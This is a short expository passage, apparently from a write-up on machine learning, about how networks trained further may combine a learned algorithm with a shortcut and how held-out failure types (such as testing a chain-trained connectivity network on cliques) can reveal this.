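The idealized model also assumes that the policies never change, so even training equally on labels A and B would not produce a model that answers both. Alice and Bob would earn about the same reward, and neither answers every question. A real network might learn to combine the two policies.

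A network with a shortcut could respond to further training similarly, using the algorithm on inputs that resemble the new examples and the shortcut on the rest. Some of the networks that classified parentheses were split in a comparable way, following the first-symbol rule only on unfamiliar strings. To detect this, a developer can leave some kinds of failure out of the further training and test the network on them. For example, someone who trains a connectivity network further on pairs of chains could test it on pairs of cliques.
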